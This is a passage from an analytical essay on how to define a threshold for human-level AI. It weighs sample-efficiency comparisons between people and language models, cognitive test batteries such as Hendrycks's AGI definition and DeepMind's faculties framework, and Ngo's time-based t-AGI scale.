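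He also treats general intelligence as a matter of degree. Anyone who wants a threshold from his theory has to add a scope (the things people learn to do) and a value (how efficiently people learn them). *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. This doubt matters more for a definition than for a threshold, which only has to give the right date for human-level AI.

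### How large the gap is

In June 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that machines are still nowhere near human efficiency. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million words between birth and adulthood. He says that developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. For 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens, the ratios are

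$$\frac{10^{13}}{2 \times 10^{8}} = 50{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{14}}{2 \times 10^{8}} = 500{,}000$$

Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which would require a training corpus of about 200 trillion tokens. Developers have disclosed smaller corpora. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, which gives ratios of 75,000 and 200,000. The true ratios are somewhat lower because a token is usually a bit shorter than a word. "A hundred thousand" would be a safer summary than "a million", though that is still an enormous gap.

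Patel makes a similar comparison for driving. He says Waymo and Tesla have needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as a teenager, even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as practice. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's total. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, which at the same speed is about 70 times the teenager's total, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Patel's range seems to fit Tesla better than Waymo, but these are rough checks because neither company trains on exactly the miles its cars have driven.

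Patel thinks recent progress has come mainly from more and better data, with little improvement in how efficiently models learn from it. For each new skill, companies hire at least hundreds of specialists to write example solutions and marking schemes. During reinforcement learning the model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. He also points to Epoch's finding that openly released models trail the best closed ones by about four months. He argues that competitors can copy data, but not training tricks, by collecting a model's answers. The short gap is weak evidence, since ideas also spread when researchers change employers and publish papers.

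### Whether bigger models would close it

Larger networks learn more from each token, so perhaps today's models are simply too small. Patel puts the brain at about 100 trillion synapses and leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, a twentyfold difference. To find out how much size could help, he uses the scaling law behind the Chinchilla model that came up in connection with Epoch's Direct Approach. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted their prediction loss with the formula

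$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from limited data.

Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in parameters would reduce it by exactly as much as a 1% increase in data. That condition is

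$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

so the size term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term, and the two add up to $(1 + \beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the data term can grow to fill the space it leaves. The smaller quantity of data $D'$ that gives the same loss as before satisfies

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

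With the published values $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, the saving is about 8.5-fold, which Patel rounds to ten. If the original gap was 50,000-fold, an infinitely large network would still need almost 6,000 times as much text as a person. He concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

Later researchers have corrected those values. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fit was poor, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the original paper had rounded the results. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fitted the law to a different collection of web text and set the two exponents equal.

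The larger worry is that the formula itself may not hold in the case Patel's argument depends on, an infinitely large model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that the formula's errors are worst when a model is very large or very small for its data. They got much better predictions by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a power, fitted at between 0.31 and 0.45 in their main experiments. This power changes the loss but not which combinations of size and data give equal losses, so the expression for the saving keeps the same form and only the fitted exponents change.

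| Fit | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1× |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1× |
| Videau and colleagues, original formula | 0.27–0.52 | 0.24–0.36 | 4.3–14× |
| Videau and colleagues, new formula | 0.32–0.77 | 0.33–0.63 | 2.6–8.6× |

None of these comes close to the gap. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are roughly equal in practice. If they are equal, the saving is $2^{1/\beta}$, and a 10,000-fold saving would need $\beta \approx 0.075$, about a fifth of the value that Muennighoff and colleagues found. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the models anyone has measured, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that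 the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates in compute. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for size alone to explain human efficiency.

The maximum saving depends on how much data the model was trained on relative to its size. Developers often train a network on far more data than the compute-optimal amount, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. For a model trained on ten times the optimal data for its size, the exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues give a maximum saving of about 29-fold, not sevenfold. The formula also assumes that a model reads each token only once. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using that much new text. Each of these increases the possible saving by only about a factor of four.

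A more serious problem is that the calculation holds the loss fixed at the level a machine reached with trillions of tokens. People are poor at predicting the next token, and language models had overtaken them by 2022. The calculation shows that current methods can't reach that loss with as much text as a person reads, but a person can't reach it either. A more useful question about learning is how capable a model could be after reading as much as a person has.

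### Training on a child's worth of words

The yearly BabyLM challenge comes close to testing this. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly as many as a child has encountered by age 13, and the organisers test its grammar and its performance on simple language tasks. The organisers reported that the winning entries in 2023 did better on those tests than models trained on trillions of words. Training on easy material first did little to help that year. In 2024, the best of 31 entries was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones.

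So a hundred million words seem to be enough to learn a good deal of grammar, and the hundred-thousand-fold gap doesn't apply to that part of language. But these models can't do the work of a 13-year-old, let alone an adult. They can't follow a long argument or plan a trip. The 2024 entries that added images did no better than the organisers' baseline models, which weakens the hope that visual input would make up the difference.

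The 2024 organisers also found that entries that used more training computation tended to score higher, even though everyone had the same limit on words. More computation can therefore make up for some of the missing data. Yang and colleagues (2025) also used computation to make up for limited data. They trained a model to write new documents from related ones in its own training corpus, then added the new documents to the corpus. This recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought, but the writing required extra computation. If developers can improve sample efficiency by using more compute in this way, a forecaster who uses sample efficiency as the threshold can't ignore compute.

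### What people bring with them

The main objection to Patel's comparison is that it compares a person who has already learned a great deal with an untrained network. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours already knows what a road is, how objects move, and that other drivers want to avoid a crash. On this view, the lessons make a small final adjustment after sixteen years of training, and the gap in sample efficiency mostly disappears once those years and the contributions of evolution are counted.

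Dubey and colleagues (2018) directly tested how much this prior knowledge matters. They gave people a simple platform game and changed its appearance without changing its rules. In one version, plain blocks replaced recognisable objects such as keys and monsters. In others, they hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made similar things look different, or turned the game on its side. Each change slowed players down. When they masked the main clues about objects all at once, the time to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. Players moved almost at random, and many memorised sequences of moves to get through.

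A machine learning program that received rewards for exploring played a smaller version of the game. Hiding the objects, their meaning or their uses made little difference, because the program had never relied on that knowledge. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike.

This result shows that people owe much of their speed to what they already know, at least in games that resemble the real world. That speed would count for less under Chollet's formula, which puts priors in the denominator. But a tenfold slowdown is much smaller than a hundred-thousand-fold gap, and the players still had plenty of knowledge, including a sense of space and the expectation that objects persist. The experiment also can't separate what players were born with from what they had learned.

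Tsividis and colleagues (2021) built a program that starts with general concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, uses them to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and plans its moves by simulating what would happen. On 90 games in the style of the old Atari console, it learned about as quickly as people. The result shows how much a few starting assumptions can achieve, but it doesn't show that current methods could learn this efficiently, because the program isn't a neural network trained from scratch.

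That weakens one of Patel's replies. He argues that evolution can't have done the equivalent of pretraining, because the genome is only 3 gigabytes and a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. The correct figure is the 750 megabytes Cotra used for her genome anchor, which strengthens his point. A genome clearly can't hold a brain's worth of learned connections, but it might hold a few general assumptions like those in the program from Tsividis and colleagues, along with drives such as curiosity that lead a child to useful experiences. Nobody knows how much of the gap these assumptions and drives would close outside simple games.

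Patel's other reply is harder to answer. If pretraining on trillions of tokens only gives a model what evolution and childhood give a person, then a pretrained model should learn its *next* skill about as quickly as an educated adult. Patel says it doesn't. He argues that an experienced programmer can learn a new language without a hundred professors, while developers need hundreds of experts to teach a model each new skill. He cites no study for this comparison, though one would be worth doing. Developers aim for reliable performance across millions of users, which takes more examples than basic competence does, so their spending on experts isn't an accurate measure of how many examples a model needs to learn a skill.

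Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, proposes a fairer version of the driving comparison. He imagines giving any of today's general learning algorithms the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He says no existing algorithm would then be able to drive like a person, and that if one could, companies would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

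A critic answered that such a model might be too large for a car. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, several thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses. Extra size would help most when a small network has to rely on huge amounts of data, as the 29-fold figure above suggests. But the critic conceded that researchers still lack some ideas for teaching a machine to drive the way people learn to. Both sides therefore think current methods are missing something, though they disagree about how much and about whether researchers already know roughly what to add.

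### Learning a game in two hours

Some game-playing programs already learn from as little play as a person does. Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 games that allows a program 100,000 actions in each, which is about two hours of play. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human reference player gets 1. EfficientZero (2021) averaged about 1.9. Its successor, EfficientZero V2 (2024), averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29.

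Both programs learn a model of how the game responds to each action. They use it to simulate moves before making them, and they revisit old experiences with the improved model to learn more. This is called model-based reinforcement learning, and language models are mostly trained without it. Those who doubt that the gap is fundamental expect much of it to close once developers find a way to use this method on open-ended problems.

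The averages combine very uneven results. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. In Crazy Climber it scored about 112,000 against the human's 36,000, but in Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards and a lot of exploring, it scored 100 against about 70,000. It did well mostly where rewards come quickly and fast reactions matter. In games that need a long search before the first reward, the program has to find out by accident what a key or a door is for, while people can guess.

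Dreamer 4 (2025), another program that learns from its own simulations, trained on 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the building game Minecraft. It learned to mine diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without playing the real game during training. Earlier programs that imitated human players used about 100 times as much data and did worse.

Byrnes doubts that these results tell us much about people. He compares them with AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, Byrnes says he would still want to know about the 40 million, because they explain how the program became so good. People also rehearse events in their heads, but someone replaying a memory is usually not paying attention to the world, so Byrnes thinks the rehearsal mostly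 takes the place of new experience.

One commenter suggested that the brain might run many fast simulations without our noticing. If so, a person's 20 hours of driving practice would also include far more than 20 hours of training, and letting a machine practice in simulation would seem less unfair. Byrnes found the suggestion implausible.

### What to count

How efficient a machine looks depends heavily on the unit used to measure data. Measured in words, a machine needs about a hundred thousand times as much data as a person. But a child also sees, hears and touches things, and most of what a word means to a child comes from those experiences.

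Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated from recordings of guinea-pig retinas that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. A child has been awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12. With a small allowance for the second eye, that comes to $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ bits. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, contains $1.6 \times 10^{14}$. By this count the child has received about 15 times as much data as the machine. Patel allows far less for the senses, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would still leave the machine with between a hundred and ten thousand times as much data as the child.

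Both Patel and Byrnes answer the argument from the senses by pointing to people who lack some of them. Byrnes estimates, from memory, that sight supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, and that sight and hearing together supply more than 99.5%. Yet he thinks people born blind and deafblind people are basically as smart as everyone else, except where the missing sense matters directly. If he is right, the extra sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent.

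This is a good argument against crediting the child with a fifteenfold advantage, but it doesn't restore Patel's ratio of a hundred thousand to one. If the eyes supply 99% of $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ bits, a blind child still receives about $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ through the other senses, which is a seventh of the text corpus. By the same reasoning, a deafblind child receives about a thirteenth. The machine therefore needs perhaps ten times as much data as the person, measured in bits.

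Neither Patel nor Byrnes cites a study of blind or deafblind people's abilities. Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This claim needs evidence too, because a deaf child in a signing family sees language all day. Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind writer, could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

| Comparison | Person | Machine | Machine's data relative to person's |
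|---|---|---|---|
| Words by adulthood | 200 million | 15–40 trillion tokens | 75,000–200,000 times |
| Bits by age 12, sighted | $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ | one fifteenth |
| Bits by age 12, deafblind | about $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ | about 13 times |
| Driving, with all waking life | 93,000 hours | 330 million hours (Tesla) | about 3,600 times |

None of these units is clearly right. A bit from the retina is usually worth less than a bit of text, because one second of looking at a wall is much like the next. A word is worth more to someone who has seen what it refers to. Chollet's definition would in principle solve this by counting only information that is relevant and new to the learner, but nobody can measure that.

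The forecaster also has to decide whether to count pretraining data. If it counts, no current system is close to human sample efficiency. If it doesn't, because pretraining stands in for evolution and childhood, the fair comparison is with an adult learning something new, and models can do some of that with very little data. A leading model will often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example, and it can use a new programming tool after reading the manual once. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from its input while its parameters stay fixed. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, given a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, learned to translate into it about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

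That is the closest thing to a matched test, since both learners had the same book, and the machine did about as well as the person. But the machine loses what it learned once the text is removed, while a person who learns a language keeps it and can build on it for years. In-context learning also works best when the new task resembles something in the training data, and with a corpus of 40 trillion tokens it is hard to be sure that any task is new. A threshold based on in-context learning should therefore require the system to keep what it learns and to improve over months of use, as a new employee does.

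### Whether human-level AI needs it

Patel thinks AI can be enormously valuable without learning efficiently. Nobody would train a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, because the training would take longer than a career. But a company only has to train a model once, and can spread the cost over billions of conversations. If it spends 100 million dollars teaching a model a skill that customers use a billion times, the training adds ten cents to each use.

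The same calculation gives a very different result for rare work. If only 200 people in the world need the skill, the company has spent half a million dollars on each of them, and it may not find enough experts to write the examples. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, involve this kind of problem every day, and he is willing to bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He says the AI companies plan to handle the remaining work by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether inefficient learners can do that.

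Human-level sample efficiency is probably too demanding a threshold for forecasting economic change, since inefficient systems could automate most common work long before they reached it. It is a better threshold for forecasting human-level AI, because learning an unfamiliar job in a few weeks is a human ability. But a system might start with so much knowledge that it rarely needs to learn anything new. It could then do almost everything people do without meeting the threshold, and the forecast date would be too late.

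People who agree about the gap draw very different conclusions from it. Byrnes guesses that the right algorithm could train a human-level system from scratch on a single gaming graphics card, though he bases this mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers that AGI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Both could be right, since a discovery might come late and then need very little hardware. Forecasters can use the size of the gap to judge how much has to change, but they can't use it to predict when someone will discover how.

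## The case for a battery of cognitive tests

Psychologists have measured human intelligence for over a century without first settling how people learn. They give each person a set of short tests, called a battery, that covers abilities such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for digits and mental rotation of shapes, and they score each ability separately. Some researchers want to test AI systems the same way and call a system human-level when it does as well as a person on every test.

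A battery of cognitive tests is attractive because it measures breadth directly, testing one ability after another and showing which ones are missing. Compute forecasts use the size of the training run as a proxy for generality, and sample-efficiency tests use how quickly a system learns.

Psychologists have evidence about how to divide up intelligence. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold, but some tests correlate more strongly than others. A statistical method called factor analysis identifies groups of closely correlated tests. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines the results of many such analyses into a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

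### Ten domains, ten points each

The most developed battery for AI comes from a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who also led the work on MMLU. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The battery covers ten domains derived from CHC, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is AGI.

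| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain splits into components worth between 1 and 6 points, and many components have a pass mark. To earn the 2 points for common sense, a system must score more than 85% on questions about everyday physics and more than 80% on questions about everyday morality, with no credit for coming close. The standard for science is the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, which American school pupils take in university-level subjects. About a fifth of the pupils who sit one get that grade. A system can earn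 full marks with any two of physics, chemistry and biology, even if it knows nothing about the third.

Other components have no fixed questions. To test memory storage, a grader might ask the system to recall an address from earlier in the day, or to summarise the end of a draft novel it read the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage because companies can train on a published dataset, whereas a grader can rephrase the questions or switch to a better test. But two careful graders can give the same system different totals, so the threshold is less fixed than a score out of 100 suggests.

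GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with most of the gain in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It did not improve in speed, in retrieving what it knows without making things up, or in storing new memories. It scored zero for storing new memories because it could not keep what it had learned from one session to the next. Users partly get around this by pasting long documents into the model's input, and get around invented facts by connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think people who mistake them for real breadth will misjudge when AGI is coming.

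Nobody seems to have published scores on the battery for the models of 2026. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for it still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The battery is meant to track progress, but the score of 57 is for GPT-5, which newer models have overtaken on most other tests.

The weights are a matter of judgement, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, and some look odd. For example, transcribing speech is worth 4 points, while planning is worth 1. GPT-5 averages 97% across knowledge, literacy and mathematics, and 40% across the other seven domains. If those first three domains made up half of the total instead of 30%, GPT-5 would score 68.

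A score of 100 is also harder to reach than it sounds. The battery has 47 scored components. If an educated adult had an independent 95% chance of passing each one, only 9% of such adults would pass them all. Because of the positive manifold, someone who passes one component is more likely to pass the others, so the real figure is higher. Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 represents a person who has mastered everything tested, and that a university degree wouldn't be enough. A system could therefore be as capable as most graduates and still score below 100.

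### What an average hides

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, memory storage, cannot learn a colleague's name, yet its average of 90% sounds close to human level. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on a standard intelligence test, but he needed care for the rest of his life.

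One remedy is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. That seems too harsh, because a system that improved enormously in nine domains would show no progress at all. Fares Fourati, a researcher at the Saudi university KAUST, looked for something in between. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that includes both:

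$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, and $p$ sets how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati doesn't choose a value of $p$. He takes the average of $M_p$ over the whole range:

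$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

In the example with nine perfect domains and one zero, $M_1$ is 90%, $M_{0.5}$ is $0.9^2 = 81\%$, and $M_{0.1}$ is $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. $M_p$ is zero for every $p \le 0$. The average over the range is about 36%.

In practice, Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks so that the calculation doesn't break down. This raises the example's coherence score only to 38%, but raises its geometric mean from 0 to 25%. Making the replacement a thousand times smaller would halve that 25%, so the geometric mean of any profile with a zero in it mostly reflects the arbitrary choice of replacement.

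| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |
| GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage | 61% | 55% | 55% |
| Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 25% | 38% |

The first two rows are Fourati's results, and his ordinary average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the 57% in the current version of the battery. The other two rows apply his formula to hypothetical profiles. In the third row, a modest gain in one domain more than doubles GPT-5's coherence score but raises its ordinary average by only three points. Fourati also ran this case, and he sees the jump as a sign that the measure finds the bottleneck. The jump is a drawback for forecasters, because a score that can double after one improvement is hard to extrapolate.

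Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzle test, on which two configurations of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-5's 24% on his measure is closer to those scores than 58% is. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't mean the same thing, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have matched a different average.

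A bigger difficulty is that the formula treats every domain as equally indispensable. A deaf adult who scored close to zero for auditory processing and full marks in everything else would get a coherence score of about 38%, the same as a system with no memory. But deafness doesn't make a person less generally intelligent, while Molaison's amnesia left him unable to live alone. Someone has to judge which abilities a general intelligence needs, because averaging scores can't settle that.

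Another option is to drop the average and set a separate pass mark for each ability. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes a scale on which a system reaches a level only if its worst result in each family of abilities meets the pass mark for that family. He has not applied the scale to any system.

A system with full marks in every domain scores 100% on all of these measures, so the choice of average affects only the estimate of how far GPT-5 was from that threshold. If somebody set the threshold lower, at 90% for instance, the choice would also affect which systems meet it.

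### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed a different part of the problem, how to define "human". They proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI and the protein program AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow.

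To count as competent AGI, a system has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. The scale doesn't list the tasks, so "most" is about as open to dispute here as it is in OpenAI's Charter.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework from the same company, starts to supply the list by naming ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

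Burnell and colleagues propose to test a system on a wide range of private tasks for each faculty and have an outside party audit the results. A demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The result for each faculty is the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. This would provide the robust comparisons with human performance that Burnell and colleagues say earlier proposals, including the Hendrycks battery, lack.

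So far the framework is only a plan, and the profiles Burnell and colleagues show are for hypothetical systems. The researchers think existing tests cover problem solving and perception fairly well but leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They say they are working with academics to build new tests.

Beating the median in all ten faculties is a much higher bar than matching a typical adult. A system that falls below the median in even one faculty has, in their words, "significant cognitive weaknesses", but by that standard so does nearly everyone. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If the scores are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is one in eleven. The higher bar may still be a sensible threshold for human-level AI, which has to do the many tasks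 that people can do collectively, but forecasters should know which bar is being used.

The two batteries also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and to judge what it accomplishes rather than how. They accept that a model will then seem more intelligent in a better harness, much as a person might with a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off search for questions of common sense and treat external memory as a contortion, meaning a workaround for a missing ability. A system that writes notes to a file after each conversation and reads them before the next might do respectably on memory under Burnell and colleagues' DeepMind protocol, if it uses the notes well, but a grader who follows Hendrycks and colleagues might give it a zero.

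### Whether "human level" picks out anything

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar (2026) argues that no choice of population would make "human level" a proper threshold, because people differ in upbringing, education, culture and access to tools. There is no standard person to compare a machine with, no agreed list of tasks, and no agreed limit on the time or equipment allowed.

He adds that people aren't general in any formal sense. They are good at the problems their surroundings and culture have prepared them for, and they fail at long calculations that a cheap computer does instantly. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, the mathematical result that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every conceivable problem. A method can therefore be good at some problems only by being worse at others, so "general" always means general over some range of tasks.

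Majumdar defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each task, a way of scoring performance, and a resource budget. He considers the claim that a system "is AGI" undefined when none of these is specified. For the same reason, he calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive "category errors".

He offers several theorems in support, but they prove less than he claims in his summary. According to one, the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, he picks a task the system does well and one it does badly, and considers two distributions that each contain only one of these tasks. This is correct, but it would be equally true of any person who does one task well and another badly.

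Majumdar says another theorem shows that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can take away a system's status as AGI, but his proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows a system to fail 5% of tasks and the system currently fails 1%, a tester would have to replace just over 4% of the mix with tasks it fails to take away its status. Only a system already at the limit could lose its status through a tiny change.

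The theorem on robustness has an error. The definition allows a system to do worse on a share of tasks after small changes, such as rewording the question. Majumdar claims the guarantee fails if the system does worse on *any* positive share, but that is true only if the permitted share is zero. If the definition permits 5% and the system does worse on 1%, the guarantee holds.

Majumdar's most striking claim is that no computer program can certify AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever. But Majumdar's own definition gives every system a limited budget, so a tester can run it on a finite battery, wait until the budget runs out and count the passes. If the range of tasks is infinite, the tester can draw a random sample. A system that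 fails 10 tasks out of 1,000 very probably has a true failure rate below 2%. This is evidence rather than proof, as is a driving test.

Majumdar's demand that claims about AGI say what "general" covers still stands, but a battery of tests with a stated population meets it. Hendrycks and colleagues list the tasks, and Burnell and colleagues specify the population. Majumdar accepts claims about AGI that include these details. His argument counts against predicting "AGI by 2030" without further detail. It gives forecasters a reason to fix the battery, the population and the permitted tools beforehand, but it doesn't show that a date forecast on those terms would be meaningless.

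The choice of reference population still affects the date. A battery based on adults who finished secondary school will probably give an earlier date than one based on experts, and neither population is the correct one. Both batteries also leave out most of what people learn to do for a living. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude specialised know-how because they want to measure the mind and not its economic value. Measuring economic value requires tests of paid work.

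### Human tests on machines

Psychologists can use a ten-minute vocabulary test to estimate far more than vocabulary, because they have given such tests to large numbers of people and know which other abilities go with a high score. Nobody has shown that the same links hold in machines, and GPT-4's results suggest that some don't.

GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for recognising letters, which was tested with questions such as what letter is missing from "do_r". A child who couldn't answer that would not be able to write an essay. GPT-4 could write one and still fail the letter test because it processes text in tokens, which are often whole words, and has little direct access to their spelling. The test measures an early step in learning to read when a child takes it, but for GPT-4 it mostly measured a side effect of how the developers had divided up the text.

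Tests of working memory have a similar problem. Most people can repeat about seven digits, and the limit is informative because they use the same store to follow an argument or do sums in their heads. A language model can copy thousands of digits from its input. GPT-4 earned full marks for working memory with text but none for deduction. Speed is even harder to compare, since it depends partly on the hardware and the network connection. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties for this reason, while it makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks battery.

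Hendrycks and colleagues, however, cite two 2024 studies, one by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac and one by Richard Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on various AI tests correlate strongly with pretraining compute. Models that do well on one test therefore tend to do well on others, which resembles the positive manifold in people. This pattern could reflect a general ability that grows with compute, or it could arise because larger training runs include more material relevant to each test. If most of the variation in scores follows compute, a battery is less independent of compute forecasts than it first appears.

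Chollet's objection to measuring skill also applies to this battery, because most of it tests what a system already knows or can do. The main exceptions are memory storage, worth 10 points, and two reasoning components, worth 5 points together, that require the system to work out an unfamiliar rule. GPT-5 scored 2 of those 15 points and 55 of the other 85.

A defender of the battery can answer that a threshold only has to detect human-level performance, however the machine achieves it. That is a good answer for the tasks in the battery, but not for the many tasks left out, where a tester has to assume that a machine with high scores will do as well as a person with the same scores. A low score is easier to interpret. GPT-5's zero for memory storage meant that a user who came back the next day had to explain everything again, whatever the cause inside the model.

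## The case for measuring how much human work a system can do

Testers can find out what work a machine can do by giving it actual work, rather than inferring this from cognitive tests. They record how long the same work takes a skilled person, so the threshold is a number of hours.

The best-known scale of this kind comes from *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. He calls a system a *t-AGI* if it does better on most cognitive tasks than most experts given time *t* for each. Only the experts have a time limit. A one-minute AGI could look up facts and answer questions about a short text. A one-hour AGI could sit exams, diagnose patients and give legal opinions, and a one-day AGI could develop apps and review scientific papers. A one-month AGI could found companies and write operating systems. A one-year AGI could do basically everything, because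 people can nearly always split longer projects into parts.

Ngo expected long tasks to be hard for machines because even people struggle to stay coherent over long periods, and because a language model drifts further from its training data the longer it works. Training on long tasks also takes more computation, which is the idea behind Cotra's horizon length. In 2023 he judged that the best systems were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs.

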